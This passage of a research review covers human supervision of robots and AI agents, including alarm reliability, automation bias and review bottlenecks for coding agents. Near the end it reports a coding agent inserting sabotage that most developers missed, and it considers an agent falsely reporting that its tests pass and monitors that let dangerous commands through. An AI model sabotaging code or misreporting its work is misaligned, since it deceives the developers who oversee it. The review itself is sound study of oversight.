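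The warehouse results are the best evidence that advice about where to look can help. Of the program's 520 possible recommendations, 480 were to unload a particular product at a particular station. A supervisor at the station already knows that the product has to come off the shelf, so such advice helps mainly by getting the jobs done in a better sequence. It may also save a little time by naming the product. The gain over people with alarms was two orders, or 9%, much smaller than the gain in the real office.

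### Why these gains did not appear in RESCU

One likely reason is the content of the advice. RESCU participants saw several robots in orange and had to work out why each one was there and what it needed. Warehouse participants read and heard one specific action, which took less thought to follow and made it easier to judge whether the advice made sense.

The RESCU policy was also less responsive because it was fixed before the mission began, whereas the warehouse and search programs recalculated their advice as conditions changed. This difference seems more important than the models' overall accuracy. The RESCU model reproduced unaided missions well, while the ground-robot search program gave useful advice even though it had learned from unrealistically reliable robots.

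Training is a weaker explanation. The computer science students in the warehouse had a full session before the one that counted, but RESCU participants also practised in each mode before their missions. The students from other fields had no earlier session, yet they still benefited more from three-step advice than from two-step advice. Experience may help people recognise good advice, but these studies provide no direct evidence that it caused the difference.

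The experiments also differed in how small a gain they could detect. With 15 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1.3 orders, the warehouse experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.4 orders. The RESCU experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three points, so it is weak evidence that recommendations don't work.

The positive results need more independent confirmation because Ariel Rosenfeld, Oleg Maksimov and Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University worked on both the ground-robot and drone studies. The two programs used different methods, which makes it less likely that all the gains came from luck with one design. But the same researchers may have made similar choices about tasks, training and interfaces. Participants also knew when they were receiving advice.

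An experiment with three versions of the same program would answer more of the open questions than another comparison of advice with no advice. One group would see only ordinary alarms, a second would also see which robot to attend to next, and a third would see the recommended action as well. The difference between the first two groups would measure the value of directing attention. Any further improvement in the third group would come from advice about what to do.

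## What happens when suggestions are wrong

People in the warehouse and search experiments followed at least 80% of the advice they received, and usually more than 90%. This helped them because the advice was mostly good. If an aid makes mistakes, following it that readily does harm, but a supervisor who double-checks everything gets little benefit from the aid. Supervisors should decide how much to rely on an aid based on how often it is wrong and what kind of mistakes it makes.

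An alarm can err by signaling a problem that doesn't exist (a false alarm) or by failing to signal a real one (a miss).

### Compliance and reliance

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two ways of responding to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to act when there is a signal, and reliance is the tendency to refrain from acting when there is none.

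Suppose an alarm sounds for robot 5 while a supervisor is steering another robot. The supervisor complies with the alarm by turning to robot 5 at once, and complies less if they first finish the current job or look for evidence that the alarm is real. If the alarm then stays silent for the next five minutes, relying on it means not looking at robot 5 in that time, rather than checking its camera every 30 seconds anyway.

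False alarms should mainly reduce compliance. After ten false alarms from robot 5, a supervisor may respond late to the eleventh alarm or ignore it, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Misses should mainly reduce reliance, because the supervisor learns that a robot can have a problem without triggering an alarm.

When the system misses a fault, the harm depends on whether the supervisor is still checking the robots. A supervisor who looks at each robot every 30 seconds will see the fault within 30 seconds. If the supervisor has stopped looking, the fault may go unnoticed for the rest of the mission.

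### Why most alerts can be false

An accurate alarm can still be wrong most of the times it sounds if real problems are rare. Suppose a system makes 1,000 checks on its robots, and 10 of those checks involve a real problem. If the alarm detects 90% of real problems and also sounds in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong, it will give 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert |
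|---|---|---|
| Real problem (10 checks) | 9 | 1 |
| No problem (990 checks) | about 50 | about 940 |

share of alerts that are real = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts)

The share of alerts that are real is therefore 9/(9 + 49.5), or about 15%. If the system checks eight robots once a minute, the supervisor gets an alert about every two minutes, but a real one about every 14 minutes. Spending 15 seconds on each false alert would take about 12 minutes out of every two hours.

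Even an alarm that caught all 10 problems would raise the share of real alerts only to 17%, whereas halving the rate of false alarms would raise it to 27%. When the alarm is silent, there is no problem 99.9% of the time. It therefore makes sense for this supervisor to rely on silence and to look at each alert briefly before dropping other work. But the one missed problem may then go unnoticed for a long time.

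### Which error does more harm

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared false alarms with misses, using a single gauge rather than several agents. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball in place and pressed a key whenever the gauge, which was deliberately hard to read, left its safe range. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were correct in 60% of the trials. One of these two alarms caught every problem but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 problems.

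When an alarm correctly signalled a problem, people responded after 0.41 seconds with the perfect alarm, 0.37 seconds with the miss-prone alarm and 1.69 seconds with the false-alarm-prone alarm. People with no alarm took 0.91 seconds in comparable trials, so the false alarms had made even correct alarms worse than having no alarm.

More surprisingly, false alarms also reduced reliance. The false-alarm-prone version never missed a problem, so its users could safely ignore the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet in silent trials they controlled the ball significantly worse than people with the perfect alarm, presumably because they kept checking the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may come to distrust the whole system instead of only its alerts.

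The misses did less damage because people compensated for them. Users of the miss-prone alarm overlooked only 5% of the problems it missed. But people have much more reason to keep checking for problems themselves when an alarm misses four out of five than when it misses one in fifty. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about rare misses, which may be more dangerous. It also had only seven or eight people in each group, and half of its trials contained a problem, far more than in most real systems.

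Other studies suggest the same pattern. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of people flying one simulated drone. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew attention from other tasks to the instruments behind the alarm. They also report that Levinthal and Wickens (2005) found similar effects when people supervised two or four drones.

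*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a later analysis of many experiments, gives more support to the simple distinction between complying with alerts and relying on silence. People complied without checking more often when a larger share of alerts was real, and relied on silence more often when a larger share of silences was correct. When the aid performed worse, they more often looked for other evidence before deciding.

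### Six robots with unreliable alarms

The Pittsburgh experiment with 48 students, which compared a display of all alarms with a shortest-job-first queue, also tested two levels of alarm reliability. Each robot's route contained ten victims and four faults. The system reported 90% of the faults to half of the students and 50% to the others. Its only errors were misses, so every alarm was real. Chien and colleagues told all the students that the system was imperfect.

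With the more reliable alarms, participants fixed significantly more robots, and more victims came into view. But they marked a smaller share of those victims on the map (p = 0.019), although finding victims was their main task. The drop was clearest among people who saw all the alarms, though it just missed significance when that group was tested alone (p = 0.051). In the shortest-job-first group, reliability did not clearly affect the share of victims marked or the number of faults fixed.

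Chien and colleagues suggest that a steady stream of repair requests took attention that people could have given to the camera pictures. The alarms marked faults but not victims, so better alarms would have drawn people away from the more important task.

At least part of the drop may be because robots pass more victims when they spend less time stopped, as probably happened in the eight-robot experiment. Suppose a student can mark about 20 victims in 15 minutes. That is 50% of the victims if 40 come into view, but 67% if only 30 do. The second result looks better only because the robots passed fewer victims. The lower share with reliable alarms therefore doesn't show that people found fewer victims or would have been better off with poor alarms.

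### What the clicks reveal

To see how people changed their approach, Chien and colleagues analysed the order of their clicks with a hidden Markov model. This kind of model assumes that a person moves between states that nobody can observe directly, and that each state makes certain actions more likely. It has two main sets of probabilities:

- An emission probability is the chance that a state produces a particular action, such as a click on a camera picture.
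- A transition probability is the chance of moving from one state to another.

The researchers sorted the clicks into six types: selecting a robot from the alarm panel, selecting one from a camera picture, selecting one from the map, steering a robot by hand, returning it to autonomous control, and adding or deleting a victim mark. A program then estimated which states best explained the sequences of clicks, with a penalty for adding states that improved the fit only slightly. It found four states in each version of the experiment.

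People who saw all the alarms at 90% reliability tended to repeat the same steps. They picked a robot from the alarm panel, steered it to its next waypoint, returned it to autonomous control and went back to the panel. At 50% reliability, this pattern was weaker. After returning a robot to autonomous control, people moved to the camera state 30% of the time, compared with less than 10% with the more reliable alarms. They had started to check for themselves, as expected when people rely less on alarms.

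With the shortest-job-first queue, the model had a state for marking victims but none for the alarm panel, and people behaved similarly at both levels of reliability. Chien and colleagues conclude that shortest job first gives stable performance even when the alarms are unreliable. A less favorable explanation is that people mostly bypassed the queue, so its errors could not affect them much.

The model describes what people did better than what they were thinking. Most of its states correspond closely to a single type of click; the steering state in the first group, for example, produced steering clicks 94% of the time. Chien and colleagues call the states cognitive, but someone may click on a camera picture because they distrust the alarms, have seen a victim, or find the picture easier to reach. Eye tracking or a few questions afterwards would help distinguish these reasons.

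### Problems that the aid does not mark

Any aid that marks some problems can make people slower to notice the ones it doesn't mark. Two possible examples are the victims in Pittsburgh and the Aalborg participant who lost sight of the other robots while responding to warnings.

Sound can make the effect stronger. In a dissertation on conflict-detection alerts, Colcombe found that auditory alerts tended to pull attention quickly to the task with the alert, to the detriment of the other task. People in that test did two tasks at once and did not supervise several agents. In drone supervision, Donmez and colleagues (2009) tried continuous sound that represented the state of a monitored task. According to Chien and colleagues, the sound helped people predict what would happen in that task but could interfere with the others.

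An alarm is meant to draw attention, so this does harm only when something more important is happening elsewhere. Some important events never trigger an alarm. With a short list of what the alarms do not cover, the supervisor would at least know what to keep looking for. In a search mission, the list might include robots searching the same room twice, as well as victims.

### Following bad advice

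Wrong advice and missing advice lead to different mistakes. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias, in which people follow the advice. They link missing advice to complacency, in which people fail to notice a problem because they expected the system to report it. Both mistakes are most likely after a long run of correct advice.

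People also follow systems they know are unreliable. Dixon and colleagues told participants in advance that the alarm would give false alarms, and the screen showed after every trial whether their response had been correct. Participants still accepted 35% of the false alarms. They had to control the ball at the same time, and the gauge took effort to read, so agreeing with the alarm was often the easiest response. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at about 75% reliability, below which people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore.

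Chien and colleagues write that people who have difficulty controlling their attention rely more heavily on aids, however reliable the aids are. Wrong suggestions may therefore do the most harm to the supervisors who most need help. Part of their evidence is an experiment by Chen, Barnes and Kenny, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, in which people supervised four simulated ground robots with advice from software called RoboLeader. Its recommendations were 60% or 90% reliable and prone to either false alarms or misses.

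A bad recommendation can also be harder to recognise than a false alarm. If an alarm sounds for a robot that is working normally, the supervisor sees the mistake after one look. But if the system recommends robot 3 when robot 7 is more urgent, the supervisor finds a real problem at robot 3 and has no reason to suspect an error. The recommendation has effectively caused a miss at robot 7. To discover this, the supervisor would have to compare the two robots, which is the work the recommendation was supposed to save.

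Recommendations can be wrong even when every sensor is accurate. RESCU's model overestimated the benefit of its policy because it assumed that people would work at the same speed. In the warehouse, students paid to follow first-come, first-served advice packed very few orders. Testing each robot's alarm would not have revealed either problem.

### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon tried to find the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes their analysis. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people's performance with an imperfect aid and with none. They scored a comparison as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if there was no significant difference. (A few extreme results scored 2 or −2.) When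 the scores were plotted against reliability, a straight line through them crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

This method treats a tiny significant effect the same as a huge one, and it scores a large effect as 0 if the study had too few participants. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration using effect sizes, which measure the difference in performance relative to the variation in the data. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and got:

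effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The effect was zero at 65% reliability, close to the earlier figure. But the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variation in the effects.

The estimate also depends heavily on one laboratory. All nine negative effects came from two studies by Dixon, Wickens and colleagues. One of these studies has the same error rates as the gauge experiment and appears to be its published version. Without the two studies, Rein and colleagues could not have calculated a crossing point, because no aid in the other ten studies made performance worse.

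Several features of the task matter as much as the percentage of suggestions that are correct. In the studies that Rein and colleagues list, the aid helped in every comparison where people had only one task, and all the negative effects came from people who had another task to do at the same time. Supervisors of several agents also divide their attention, which is a reason to require more reliable aids for them. The second task may not fully explain the negative effects, though, because the studies that included one also tested some of the least reliable aids.

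The effort of checking an alert matters too. In one visual search task, only 23% of the aid's alerts were real, but people still did much better with it than without it. The alerts showed them where to look, and checking a few wrong places was probably quicker than searching the whole picture. The false-alarm-prone gauge alarm made people perform much worse, even though 56% of its alerts were real. There was only one gauge, so the alarm didn't help them find where to look, and they still had to do the difficult reading themselves.

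The reliability figure depends on what the researchers count. The alarm in the base-rate example is 95% reliable because it is correct in about 950 of 1,000 checks. Leaving out the 940 correct silences lowers the alarm's reliability to 15%. An alarm that never sounds would be 99% reliable by the first count. Rein and colleagues had this problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft are on course to come too close together. The tool's reliability was above the 65% line if they counted its correct silences generously and below it if they counted none.

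The 70% figure is therefore a reasonable warning sign for an aid to someone busy with other work, but not a pass-or-fail standard. Chien and colleagues' experiment can't provide a better figure for supervisors of robots because it had no group without alarms.

### Reducing the damage

One option is to show how confident the system is, for example with a yellow signal for a possible problem and a red one for a probable problem. Lee and colleagues (2004) tested such graded warnings in cars. Chien and colleagues report that drivers in that study kept a larger safety margin, responded inappropriately to fewer nuisance warnings and trusted the system more. Colcombe compared three-level alerts with two-level alerts and found less benefit. Even with the extra level, a low alarm threshold still harmed people's performance on their other task. A weak signal may still interrupt people, so grading is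 more likely to help if the lowest level is easy to ignore.

Schuler tested whether telling people how likely an alert was to be correct helped them search images for threats while doing a tracking task. Those who were told adjusted their behaviour faster than those who had to learn from experience. The gain was small, but it is easy to tell supervisors that about one alert in seven is real. None of these three tests involved one person supervising several agents.

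A system can also give reasons for its suggestions. "Robot 4: wheels turning, position unchanged for 20 seconds" is easier to evaluate than "Attend to robot 4", because a supervisor who knows that the robot is waiting at a door can reject the suggestion at once. The evidence for this is indirect. The computer science students in the warehouse followed two-step advice less often than one-step advice, possibly because the purpose of two-step advice was less obvious, but Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test the same advice with and without a reason. Reasons also take time to read. In the StarVis experiment, people did better when they could preview how a delay would affect one drone, but not when the preview covered all four.

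Changing the alarm's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a stricter threshold in the base-rate example lowers detection from 90% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%. The supervisor now gets 8 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so 45% of alerts are real. The 40 fewer false alerts save 10 minutes if each takes 15 seconds, but the alarm misses one more problem. The stricter threshold is better if a missed problem leaves a robot standing still for five minutes, but much worse if it makes a drone crash. Different faults on the same robot may therefore need different thresholds.

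The gauge experiment gives some support to higher thresholds, because false alarms slowed people down more than misses did at the same overall reliability. Higher thresholds also did best most often in the simulated tests of the six-drone search. Neither result covers situations where a single miss is disastrous.

Supervisors can also practise with an aid that fails. In another of Schuler's experiments, 125 people used aids with different error rates and learned after each trial whether they had been right. Over the session, their responses to alerts and to silence moved closer to the strategy Schuler calculated to be best, though that strategy still needs testing. This kind of feedback is often missing at work. A supervisor who looks into a false alarm soon finds out it was false, but may never learn of a problem that both the supervisor and the alarm missed. A simulator can show those missed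 problems at the end of the session.

But realistic practice would contain very few misses. With the alarm in the base-rate example, a trainee would encounter one miss in 1,000 checks, which take about two hours with eight robots. Trainers would have to add more misses to make the practice useful, and trainees might then conclude that the alarm misses problems far more often than it does. Telling them the real rate would reduce that risk.

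## Supervising AI software agents and driverless fleets

Most of the experiments so far have used simulated robots in sessions of less than an hour. Many software developers now supervise several AI agents as part of their daily work, and companies with driverless taxis employ people to help cars that can't decide how to proceed. These settings show how people divide their attention in real jobs, but controlled comparisons are rare.

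### Running several coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that writes, runs and corrects code to complete a task. Its supervisor approves actions, answers questions, checks progress and reviews the finished work. A supervisor of several agents may face all of these demands at the same time.

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 people from Microsoft's research organisation who regularly ran agents in parallel. Eight of them usually ran three at a time. Ten arranged their windows so they could see every agent at a glance, and some watched for a small animation to stop. They still sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer. Questions and errors needed the quickest response but were also the events people were most likely to miss. The interviews don't measure how long the agents waited, but the problem resembles the unnoticed waits in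 the four-drone experiment.

Staying to watch an agent doesn't solve this. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. They often couldn't tell whether a run would take seconds or an hour. Ten often watched in case the agent went wrong, and one of them stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agents' running commentary hard to follow, and one reported missing the end of a run "all the time" while watching for it. Eleven reported switching to other work during a run, and seven reported turning to their phones or social media.

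Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of neglect times for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished or asked something, or the user interrupted. By January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If the supervisor needs 45 seconds to read the result of a median turn and reply, the fan-out formula gives two agents. If a 45-minute turn takes 15 minutes to review, the formula gives only four. Letting agents work alone for longer may therefore add less capacity than it seems, because there is more to review at the end.

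Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. New users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean that someone caught a mistake. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rates also don't measure how many mistakes passed without an interruption.

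Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A third of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches, and only 11% asked for approval or confirmation. (Claude itself sorted the stops and interruptions into categories, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.)

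### Approving actions one at a time

A permission request is like an alarm that sounds before every action, risky or not. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. They look harder at larger decisions and reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. A plan covers a whole piece of work, while permission requests can come dozens or hundreds of times a day.

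Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run a coding exercise with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

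Anthropic was promoting the automated check when it published these results. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers at work. The decline over a session is also less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The early and late figures therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

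Still, these objections can't easily explain why 86% of people approved a clearly dangerous command. The developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests tire people out, but points out that the automated check missed 11%. Adding the human check back would hardly have helped, since the testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the automated check let through.

Supervisors might review requests more effectively if they receive fewer of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of spotting danger depends on the workload. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 200 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. A low threshold sends the reviewer 100 actions, including all 10 dangerous ones, but the reviewer is tired and stops only five. A higher threshold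 sends 20 actions, including eight dangerous ones. If the reviewer then spots 80% of those, about six are stopped. Whether the higher threshold stops more dangerous actions depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which the paper assumes rather than measures.

### Review as the bottleneck

Developers usually submit finished code as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests completed per engineer.

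The company reached the goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The right-hand column below combines these changes, assuming the shares and the total have the same starting point.

| Kind of review | Share of pull requests | Number for every 100 pull requests at the start |
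|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% → 68% | 89 → 211 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% → 21% | 39 → 65 |
| No human review | 11% → 32% | 11 → 99 |
| Automated AI review | 19% → 84% | 19 → 260 |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The number of reviews with comments grew by about two-thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, but their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

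These numbers are good evidence that review was a limit at this company, because people did not do twice as much detailed reviewing when the load doubled. But the study measured what reviewers wrote, which is only a rough guide to how much attention they paid. They may have had less to say because an AI reviewer had already pointed out the problems, and someone can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. The company also began approving some changes automatically late in the study.

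It is unclear whether lighter review lowers software quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss defects that surface later. AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes of similar size to go from first human review to completion. The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so other companies may not see such a large increase in output or such pressure on reviewers.

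Reading speed helps explain the bottleneck. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. At these speeds, a single agent produces text six to nine times faster than a supervisor could read it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they run, because reading only the finished work is quicker but can't reliably catch errors. There is little evidence that people catch more errors when they do this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of a computer-operating agent using a detailed record of its steps, and missed small errors that mattered. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident,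 but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The added confidence could do harm if it leads a busy supervisor to check less.

Supervisors can also accept an agent's harmful work despite a warning. Long and colleagues describe an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. When a monitoring system explicitly warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code.

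### A dashboard for several agents

In the second part of their work, Long and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with several coding agents. Sixteen people from the same company worked on two small projects, each with six tickets (written descriptions of changes to make) and a limit of 20 minutes. For one project they used ordinary coding agents, and for the other they also had ParallelPilot. Half used ParallelPilot first.

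ParallelPilot suggested which tickets could run in parallel, logged what each agent did and showed a card for each agent. The card blinked yellow when its agent needed an answer and turned green when the agent reported that it had finished. A star marked any session that had to finish before other work could start, which amounts to a weak recommendation.

| Average result | Ordinary tools | With ParallelPilot |
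|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

All the differences were significant except the one in feeling of control. Participants also did not feel significantly more successful at redirecting agents. ParallelPilot made it easier to see that an agent needed something, but apparently did not make it easier to know what to do about it.

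The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from better-directed attention, because ParallelPilot also did much of the planning. Planning matters when agents depend on one another. One developer interviewed earlier found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the work in sequence. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said that in their later session without it, they applied what they had learned about planning. If this helped, the experiment underestimates the value of planning.

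The task also left out code review, which was the bottleneck in He and colleagues' study. Long and colleagues checked that the reported tickets matched actual changes to the code, but did not report testing how well the code worked. Someone who runs more agents and looks less closely at each could complete more tickets in 20 minutes but spend longer fixing the code the next day. Participants' comments gave some reason to worry about this. One described "giving up my internal representation" of the work, and another said they were less likely to inspect it deeply. Nine of the 16 participants found the output equally easy to verify with or without ParallelPilot, four found it easier with the tool, and three found it easier without it.

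Other recent aids focus on a single agent. Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar, a chat panel that points out decisions the agent has made and suggests directions to explore while it works. Sixteen people spent less time away from their task with Sidecar and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but reported a higher workload. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about records of agents' work. They took an average of 90 seconds with a new display and 145 seconds with an existing one. Faster answers could help a supervisor returning to an agent after an hour, but the experiment did not test whether people made better decisions.

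### Ranking work for review

When a team can't review everything carefully, an aid could put the most important work first. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 25% used AI to prioritise their attention between changes and 13% to prioritise between whole pull requests. The survey doesn't show whether the rankings are good.

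*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes one way to rank items for review, in this case translations of English sentences into formal logic. If the source of a translation and a separate AI judge agree on it, it goes to the end of the queue because it is least likely to be wrong. The paper measures success by how quickly the accuracy of the whole collection rises as a reviewer works down the list. But the reviewer is simulated and corrects every error it reaches, and the permission experiment suggests that real reviewers correct far fewer.

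Checking the most likely errors first isn't always the best policy. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares ways of ranking answers for a reviewer who can check only one in five. Choosing at random leaves 80% of the wrong answers unchecked. Ranking by likelihood of error leaves 60.5%, close to the 60% a perfect ranking would leave. A third method also estimates how much the reviewer could do about each error and how much difference that would make. It catches hardly any more wrong answers than ranking by likelihood alone, but does much better on a score that accounts for repairs (0.716 compared with 0.881, where lower is better).

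Reviewing an answer that is almost certainly wrong can waste time if the reviewer can't find the right one. A less suspicious change to a payment system may deserve attention first, because the reviewer can fix it and a mistake would be expensive. Smith's rule, from the section on calculating where attention should go, also accounts for the time each review takes, which matters a lot when some take two minutes and others an hour.

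Neither ranking study used human reviewers. The most important question here is whether someone supervising several software agents does better with a ranked list than with an unranked one, and those two studies and the ParallelPilot experiment leave it open.

### Driverless cars that ask for help

Staff who help driverless cars have a narrower job than developers. Waymo explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants do not continuously monitor vehicles. When it is unclear how a car should proceed, the car sends a request, an assistant answers, and the car's software can accept or reject the advice. A separate US team handles more complex events, such as collisions.

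Most of the time, then, the car's software determines when the car needs attention. Waymo told Congress that its staff had never driven its cars remotely. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training. Tesla's staff can take control and drive at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Steering a car takes a person's full attention for as long as it lasts, whereas answering a question may take only a few seconds.

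In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for about 43 vehicles. The assistants work as a pool rather than each looking after 43 cars, so this ratio is not a fan-out. A pool handles irregular demand much better than separate supervisors would. If requests came at random and kept each assistant busy 30% of the time, about 30% of requests would have to wait if each assistant served a fixed group of cars, but almost none would wait if any of the 70 could answer any request.

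The ratio doesn't show how busy the assistants are either. If each of the 43 cars needed one minute of help every two hours, the work would take up 36% of one person's time. If each needed a minute every half hour, it would take 143% of that person's time. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

Waymo's figures give an upper limit on the average time staff spend on each ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 11,800 hours a week, and the cars complete about 400,000 rides in that time. That allows at most 1 minute 46 seconds per ride if staff never pause, and the true average could be far lower. This average also doesn't measure how long cars wait for an answer or whether the answer is right.

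The seven companies said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Edward J. Markey's office disputes this, citing a case from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Although Markey is a critic of the industry and wants federal rules for remote assistance, the case is an exception to the companies' claim. His report doesn't establish why the assistant was wrong, but it suggests a slow connection as one possible cause.

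A slow connection can give remote staff an outdated view of the street. The companies that reported average one-way delays between cars and staff gave figures from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. Several companies said that a car will usually pull over if it can't reach staff in time. A long wait is therefore less dangerous for a car than for a drone flying towards a hazard, provided the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

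### Which robot findings apply

The robot experiments mostly studied agents that stop when something goes wrong. Coding agents stop too, so the finding that a clear status display helps people notice stopped agents probably applies to them. Developers miss agents' questions at work, and people using ParallelPilot reported noticing far more of them. Noticing should be less of a problem for Waymo's assistants, because they wait for requests instead of dividing their attention among dozens of cars.

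A coding agent can finish on time with code that looks right but is wrong. On a status display, it looks the same as an agent that did the job properly, so the supervisor finds the problem only by reading or testing the code. The closest case in the robot studies is a robot searching the same room twice, which no fault alarm reports. Alarms that go off when an agent stops may therefore catch a much smaller share of the important problems with software agents than with robots.

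Software agents' reports about themselves are also harder to trust than a robot's. A robot can check its wheel readings against its laser scanner, a separate source of information. ParallelPilot's summaries come from a language model that reads the agents' logs. If an agent wrongly reports that its code passes all the tests, the summary may repeat the error and the card will turn green. A tool that runs the tests itself would provide an independent check, but only of what the tests cover.

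The finding that people stop checking when nearly every alert is harmless seems to apply directly to software agents. The permission experiment found this kind of failure with them, and the effect may be stronger than in the robot studies because there are many more requests.

Evidence about what order to work in is harder to apply to code review. Review times vary so much that doing the shortest reviews first could greatly reduce waiting, but it would also keep postponing large changes, and a serious mistake in one of those could delay other work for days. Finished code can also wait overnight without harm, so a developer has more time to choose an order than someone supervising eight robots in an eight-minute mission.

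It is also unclear what happens when a system picks a supervisor's next task. This slowed people down slightly in RESCU. Someone returning to a coding agent after three hours may need several minutes to recall what they asked for and what has changed since. One developer interviewed by Long and colleagues had forgotten their instructions to an agent by the time they got back to it. The delay could be much longer than in RESCU but still take up a smaller share of the total time if the review lasts an hour. Waymo's assistants face a similar problem with every request, since each comes from a car they weren't watching. An experiment could measure how much this missing context affects them by showing half of the assistants a replay of the car's last 20 seconds and comparing how quickly and accurately both groups answer.
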